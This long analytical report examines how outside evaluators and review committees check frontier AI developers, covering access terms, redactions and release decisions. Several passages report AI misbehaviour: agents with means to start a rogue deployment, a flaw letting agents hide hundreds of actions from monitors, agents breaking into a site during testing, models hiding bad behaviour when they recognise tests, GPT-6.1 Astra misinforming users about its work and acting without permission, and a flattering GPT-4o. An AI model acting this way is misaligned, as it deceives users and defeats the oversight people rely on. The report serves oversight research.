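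Developers also use their models internally, often before release, to write code and run experiments. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm during internal use even if no customer ever uses it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied this kind of use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security measures. METR could not have settled this by testing the models alone, because the agents' opportunity depended on how well each company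 monitored them.

Records of internal use can also reveal behaviour too rare to turn up in a test. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A developer whose staff gave the model a million tasks should have about 100 cases in its logs, though someone would have to recognise them.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the evaluator Apollo Research on models that pretend to share their developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo measured how often a model withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. After special training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted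 the results.

The distortion could in principle be very large. A model would also score 0.4% if it still misbehaved 13% of the time in real use but recognised 97% of the tests and behaved well in those. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, but records of what the model did for employees who were not testing it might.

A company's private documents can change an evaluator's conclusion too. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and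 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

That November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

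Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how much an evaluator had checked for itself. Several of these researchers work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that would do the checking.

At AAL-1, described as the peak of current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. For example, it might find that a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, but rely on the company's assurance that customers will get the same model and safeguards. At AAL-2, the evaluator sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It could compare the company's description of its monitoring with the monitoring records, but would still have to trust that the records were complete.

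An evaluator at AAL-3 would assume even less and examine a wider range of systems, procedures and risks. It would still have to trust the company not to try hard to mislead it, for example by training a model on undisclosed computers. The evaluator could rule out deception about anything important only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for research and trials to make them feasible. A sound finding can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions end.

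### When the developer approves the report

OpenAI's contracts with evaluators gave it the right to approve their publications, according to excerpts the company published in 2025. The contracts defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator who disagreed with a cut to its publication could not freely explain what it had agreed to.

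Another, looser excerpt lifted the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempted noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI had released to the public. An evaluator that found a fault before release could look for it again in the public version and publish what it found there. That would not help if the fault appeared only in a version without safeguards, or if readers needed to know before the release.

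Approval was still a condition of publishing in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. METR said at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of it.

METR negotiated more freedom for the Frontier Risk Report, published in May. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR used the approved information to write a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

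Any company could also withdraw without public notice any time before approving the disclosure of its information, so a reader who sees four companies named can't tell whether a fifth took part and left after reading its private report. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says its need for good relations with developers affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Continued access to developers is one of the non-monetary rewards that concerned Tirole. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR listed them.

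METR's other reviews show that an evaluator in this position can still publish unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, it criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. For an earlier review, published in March, Anthropic let METR (2026) read the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed the redactions against four criteria, which gave readers an outside opinion on passages they could not see.

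OpenAI tried working more closely with outside evaluators that summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and used OpenAI's devices under escort. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

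OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redacted material. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge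 them publicly.

The third tier adds access close to that of an employee. So far METR is the only evaluator in it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic has also given up any veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices.

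METR's team can't see customer data or legally privileged information. It normally can't see model architecture either, because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when a question of risk requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

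Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may also be the information needed to assess its models' risks. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

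### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR ran into that difficulty in a separate project at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

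METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as the report discloses at the start.

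METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see that evidence is missing but can't assess it themselves. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

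Some of the evidence called for scepticism even before redaction. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR gave these figures very little weight, because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Deeper access gave METR more hard data, but also more evidence of this kind to interpret.

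Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing exactly what was causing the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

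His argument is plausible, but only people who have seen the missing evidence can judge whether it justifies this much redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, executives and in some cases a regulator. A regulator could then decide whether a passage would help competitors.

The November report does not show how the new third-tier terms work in practice. McCandlish says the project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. In the November project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while for the embedded team it is supposed to redact only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. If Anthropic interprets "model architecture" broadly, the difference may be small.

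### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's assignment in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether the models could covertly work against their developer and whether the company would notice. They will test four claims:

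1. Training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator with access only to a finished model could try to test the second claim and part of the fourth. To test the first and third, it needs training data and records of internal use.

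METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, training records and reports from the monitoring system. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations also plan to conduct another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings to help monitor and correct training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Because Goodfire is acting mostly on OpenAI's behalf, its work may make the models safer without telling the public much about them.

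Apollo will publish two reports, including its methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also withhold data from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because providing the data is technically infeasible. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

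The rules on what employees say are stricter. Apollo can discuss matters of substance only with staff OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

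Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was out of action for a week. If Apollo can check the logs and finds a gap, it no longer needs the engineer's word. If the logs fall outside the agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. The rule is reasonable because it keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, and a recollection is much harder to verify than a log. But OpenAI, the company under examination, decides both whether to release the logs and whether to confirm the account.

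The table compares five of the arrangements.

| | Frontier Risk Report, four developers | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's research-speed study at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Close to that of risk assessment staff, with three excluded categories | Selected models, data and periods; approved staff |
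| Team size | Not stated | 2 | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | One-month assessment window | 3 weeks | 11 weeks | Not stated | 4 months |
| Approval before publication | For non-public information, not for the report | Only a broad summary agreed for publication | Not for the highest-level conclusions | No | Not for conclusions; attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
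| Redactions | Any non-public information | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to object publicly | METR noted only highly relevant redactions | Could not disclose redactions | Could disclose redactions and their importance | Can dispute redactions without revealing their content | Can explain how redactions affect conclusions |
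| Described by | METR | CNA | METR, Bot Mutiny | NDTV, Clubic | Mowshowitz, UA.News |

All these teams are small. The research-speed study took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo's team will put in two person-years if all six work full time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents it can now read.

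METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in only about six person-weeks, so a small team can be worth giving access to. Krell's objection is stronger when a team finds nothing. Six people who read a tenth of the relevant records would probably miss a problem that appears in only one record, so they should report how much they read.

### Altman's September pledge

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and spoke of "employee-like access". Critics of the November agreements say OpenAI has not delivered that access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read employees' discussions there might learn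 of a problem that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review.

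Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and likes the choice of the four evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its obligations under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. This looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat from that promise, though he hopes that he is wrong and that the programme is a first step.

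The critics are right about the November terms. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval before speaking to its staff, whereas an employee can ordinarily speak to a colleague without it. Anthropic also withholds some material from METR's embedded team, but it encourages its staff to talk to the team, which puts METR much closer to an employee's position. OpenAI's better argument is that this is a first phase. In June it could approve or block METR's whole account of a model, but in November it agreed that Apollo could publish unfavourable conclusions and complain about missing evidence. Whether OpenAI keeps its September promise depends on what it offers next.

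### What employees will risk saying

In October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, in which the company's agents broke into a site that hosts AI models. He later called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as an employee and were not simply hired for a specific job.

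Boise State Public Radio quotes a statement from OpenAI about the evaluation programme but gives no explanation from the company for the dismissals. Neither the three employees' complaints about the programme nor Korbak's contact with evaluators establishes that OpenAI dismissed the employees for supporting it.

The dismissals could still make other employees more careful. An engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem can judge the risk mainly by what has happened to colleagues. If she sees even a slight chance that they lost their jobs for being too helpful to outsiders, she may answer the evaluator's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

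Apollo's terms add to the risk for such an engineer. If she is not on the approved list, OpenAI learns that she wants to talk before she has said anything of substance. If she is on it, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to attest to what she said. If only three people knew about the problem, the company can then guess who mentioned it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of retaliation applies here. Apollo could protect her by treating her remark as a lead and looking for the evidence in data it already has. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would protect her better, because OpenAI would not know what she had said.

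### One evaluator's mistake, several developers

An evaluator with generous access and complete freedom to publish can still make mistakes. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that Irregular, a contractor that tests the security risks of AI models, had misconfigured tests it ran for the company. Google confirmed in September that the problem had affected it too. Irregular had other prominent clients, including OpenAI, which lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside work it reviewed before publication. That does not mean the same fault affected the GPT-5 tests.

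Developers share evaluators because few organisations have the necessary skills, but sharing makes it more likely that the same error affects every developer. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of setting up its tests wrongly. If four developers each hire a different evaluator, the chance that all four have faulty tests is about 1 in 160,000. If they all hire the same one and it uses the same set-up for everyone, the chance is 1 in 20. The average number of developers affected is the same in both cases. With a shared evaluator, comparing the four results would not reveal the fault, because all of them would contain it.

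The same concern applies to methods. METR has assessed models or safety practices at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a flaw in how it searches for misbehaviour could affect what the public believes about all four. Sharing an evaluator also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the flaw, every other client can check for it if the first client discloses it promptly or the evaluator is free to warn them. A contract that treats the evaluator's own work as the developer's confidential information could delay such a warning.

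Outside testing also means running a powerful model in an environment that the developer may not control. After incidents involving Claude, Anthropic began imposing security requirements on outside evaluators as it resumed external cybersecurity tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The developer therefore has good reason to inspect the evaluator's test environment before handing over the model. It can do this without gaining any say over the results if the contract separates permission to run a test from permission to publish the findings.

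## When can a review committee stop a release?

A review committee can stop a release only if its decision binds the people who would otherwise go ahead. Even then, it can judge only the models that come before it. Five questions help to establish how much power a committee has:

1. Who appoints its members, and who can remove them?
2. Who decides what it reviews?
3. Does it get evidence directly, or only through management?
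4. Can it order tests of its own?
5. Must the company obey its decision?

The fifth question gets the most attention, but a bad answer to any of the others can make a binding vote worthless. A committee that can veto every release will still approve a dangerous model if management gives it a reassuring summary. It also matters what happens when the committee says nothing. The release has to wait if the company needs the committee's approval, but if the committee can only object, the company can release the model while the members are still reading.

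### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

This committee could only make recommendations to the full board when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review, was one of the four directors leading it. The chief scientist and the heads of several safety teams were also members (IT Brew, *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024).

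OpenAI changed the committee that September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair of a four-person committee without Altman. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether it could act alone.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the committee gained the right to control safety procedures and halt releases. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025),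 that the committee's concerns extend well beyond catastrophic risks and include chatbots that could harm people's mental health.

The committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on the restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than any written rule, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or what OpenAI changed as a result. Nor does it know how many releases the committee reviewed, so it can't tell what share of them the committee asked to delay.

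The committee's independence is harder to defend. Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The others may have to approve a product's sales plan as company directors and delay the product as Foundation directors. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, they must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety, even if a delay costs shareholders money. But the Foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the restructuring, so a costly delay could also reduce the money it has for charity.

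The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026. He appears to fill the position, since the Foundation says he will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated models for the US government, so he can question technical evidence that most directors would have to accept. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

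Much of the committee's evidence still comes through management. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for "major model releases", which gives them some influence over what counts as major. It also receives regular reports and meets representatives of the safety teams. Kolter can get information more directly under the California agreement, which gives him access to the company's board meetings and all safety-related information, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. But he has to know what to ask for, and the committee's members work part-time.

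Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee's members, although it had hired people to give out grants. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee gets the money, staff or direct access to models that it would need to run its own tests.

Suppose ten of 100 planned releases have a serious fault, and the company's tests catch six of them. The other four reach the committee with good results. If the committee sees only those results, it has no reason to stop any of the four, however independent its members are. If it could order separate tests that catch 60% of faults, it would stop two or three. It would stop fewer if the new tests tended to miss the same faults as the old ones.

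The wording of the committee's powers is also ambiguous. Not For Private Gain describes an approval right over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. A broad reading would let the committee stop a training run, while a narrow one might let it stop only a product launch.

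### Danger before a release

A power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because it happened during a test.

According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, days before the attack. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

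The committee is supposed to oversee safety practices during development as well as at release, so these decisions arguably fell within its remit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them in time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation, but that doesn't show what the committee knew in June.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the attorney general's allegation that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the Foundation is also a defendant and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims. If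 the case goes forward, it may reveal how many of those incidents the committee heard about.

Staff can also tell a committee things that management has not. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote to the committee directly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they disputed the rumours about their dismissal and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They had already lost their jobs, so their letter doesn't show that a current employee could safely send one.

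OpenAI's written safety rules could do more to support the committee. Not For Private Gain notes that the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework, which governs when a model is safe to release, assigns the main technical judgements to an internal Safety Advisory Group and does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but it designated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks without first updating the framework.

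OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and it slowed some training in the meantime. Until the framework is revised, the committee has to judge the most dangerous models without an agreed standard. That gives the committee more discretion, but also makes it easier for management to argue that its chosen safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's trust and Meta's content board

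People often mention two other bodies alongside OpenAI's committee, but neither reviews model releases in the same way.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts through the company's board. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and the number it can elect rises in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

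The trust's power to elect directors therefore gives it a powerful but slow way to influence a release. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could try to persuade the directors or eventually replace some of them, but they could not cancel a launch planned for the following week. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another company officer made deployment decisions. They had to share certain decisions with the board and the trust before going ahead, which gave the trustees information and a chance to object but did not give them a veto.

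Meta's Oversight Board mainly decides whether Facebook, Instagram and Threads should have removed or kept particular posts. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"*, an Italian report, compares it with OpenAI's committee and notes that no member of the Oversight Board sits on Meta's board of directors. The Oversight Board chooses its cases from those users and Meta refer to it, and it can ask Meta for information and consult outside experts. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but can reject its wider policy recommendations.

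The Oversight Board looks stronger than many corporate committees on the first and fifth tests. Its binding decisions concern posts, though, so it could criticise the effects of a Meta AI model but could not stop the company from releasing one.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, the committee's power depends on the rules each company writes for it.

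| Body | Who chooses its members | What its decision binds | How it could stop a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Safety measures and releases | By ordering a halt |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The election of some or most directors | By persuading or replacing directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board itself, with trustees making the formal appointments | Individual content decisions | It has no such power |
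| Board committee under the White House accord | The company's board | Whatever the company agrees to | It depends on the company's rules |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Committees are most useful when the evidence conflicts, as it did before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI published a detailed account of the release in May 2025, after withdrawing the update.

The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, staff ran automated evaluations, and a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

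Some expert testers who had talked to the model at length said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company had to weigh good quantitative results against these vague concerns. It released the model and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because people tend to like flattery. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering. A flattering update does well in the user test 90% of the time, and an ordinary one 60% of the time. After a good result, the odds that the update is too flattering are

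(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.60) = 1/6

which is a probability of about 14%. The good result has made flattery more likely. Now suppose that testers complain about 70% of flattering updates and 10% of ordinary ones. Their complaint multiplies the odds by seven, raising the probability to about 54%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each signal is informative on its own, but it shows how a vague complaint can deserve more weight than a precise measurement of the wrong thing.

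In its account, OpenAI says "we" made the decision and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee already had authority over releases, and Kolter's later description of its work would cover a chatbot that reinforces a vulnerable person's delusions. But the update revised an existing model, so management may not have considered it a major release that called for a briefing.

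Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user tests looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and run an early trial phase for users who volunteered. These changes made testers' objections count for more inside the company, but gave testers neither a veto nor an independent committee to appeal to.

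### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 and decided the other way, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, the model sometimes misinformed users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

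Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what the company calls laziness, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work (The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*).

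Both reports attribute the decision to the company and neither mentions the committee, so on the available evidence, management made it. The committee might have privately asked for more data or advised against the release, but OpenAI has not said so. The two formal delays in Kolter's testimony came earlier, so this was not one of them.

Jain is not independent of management either. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report, says OpenAI made her interim head of safety in July and placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that combining the teams would let safety staff influence models and launches earlier. This is an advantage because they can correct a problem during training instead of finding it just before a launch. But the people judging a model then report to someone partly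 responsible for producing it.

The decision looks sound, and it was costly enough to take seriously. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. To answer the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising its model's power, he points to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns.

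Jackson still objects to a private company making this decision alone. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and its competitors may be less cautious. He wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A company committee could not fully answer this objection even if it had made the decision, because competitors would not have to follow its decision.

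OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but the 2026 decision doesn't show that it would now stop a model because a few testers felt that something was wrong. In 2025, the company had no measurement of the fault, whereas in 2026 its tests had measured deception and unauthorised actions. Management was also under much more pressure in 2026, after a summer of incidents.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

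A company can also weaken review by changing who reviews its ordinary products. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of product-risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked updates for dangers such as privacy violations and harm to children, and most updates needed their approval before release.

Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision from an AI system. The system would identify risks and list requirements, and the team would confirm that it had met them before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, although a team could still request it. NPR reported that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

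Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. This is a reasonable way to use reviewers' time if the company can tell which decisions are low-risk. But that judgment depends largely on the product team's answers to the questionnaire. The team will leave out any danger it doesn't recognise, and a deadline gives it a reason to describe its product as routine.

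That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. According to an internal memo, automation had reduced the need for manual review. The company was by then acting on the plan, but the cuts don't show that its reviews had got worse. To find out, Meta could have people recheck a random sample of the automated approvals and count the serious risks the system had missed.

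### Independent judgement or borrowed approval

The best argument for a committee is that it makes objections harder to ignore. The testers who disliked GPT-4o could only advise the people who wanted to launch it. If a member of a committee with binding power had shared their unease, she could have delayed the release while someone looked for the cause. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee can cause such delays just by asking for more data.

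A committee may also influence a release without vetoing it. If managers know that the committee will reject an AI model with poor safety results, they may fix the model first or never propose the release. The number of vetoes would then understate the committee's power, just as the absence of bribes in Tirole's model does not mean that nobody would have offered one. This may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, though nothing in the public record shows it.

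But a committee that did nothing would also record few vetoes. It might meet after management had already decided, read a summary by the staff who built the model, and approve the release. Its approval could do harm if regulators or the public then asked fewer questions. The attorneys general accepted OpenAI's restructuring partly because of the powers they secured for the nonprofit, but critics told CalMatters that the for-profit company could still end up in charge.

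Kolter's two formal delays are good evidence that OpenAI's committee is more than a formality, but they don't show that it disagreed with the company's own safety staff. If the staff had already recommended a delay, the committee added authority, which is still useful when a product team wants to overrule them. It also added judgement if it found a reason to wait after the staff had recommended release.

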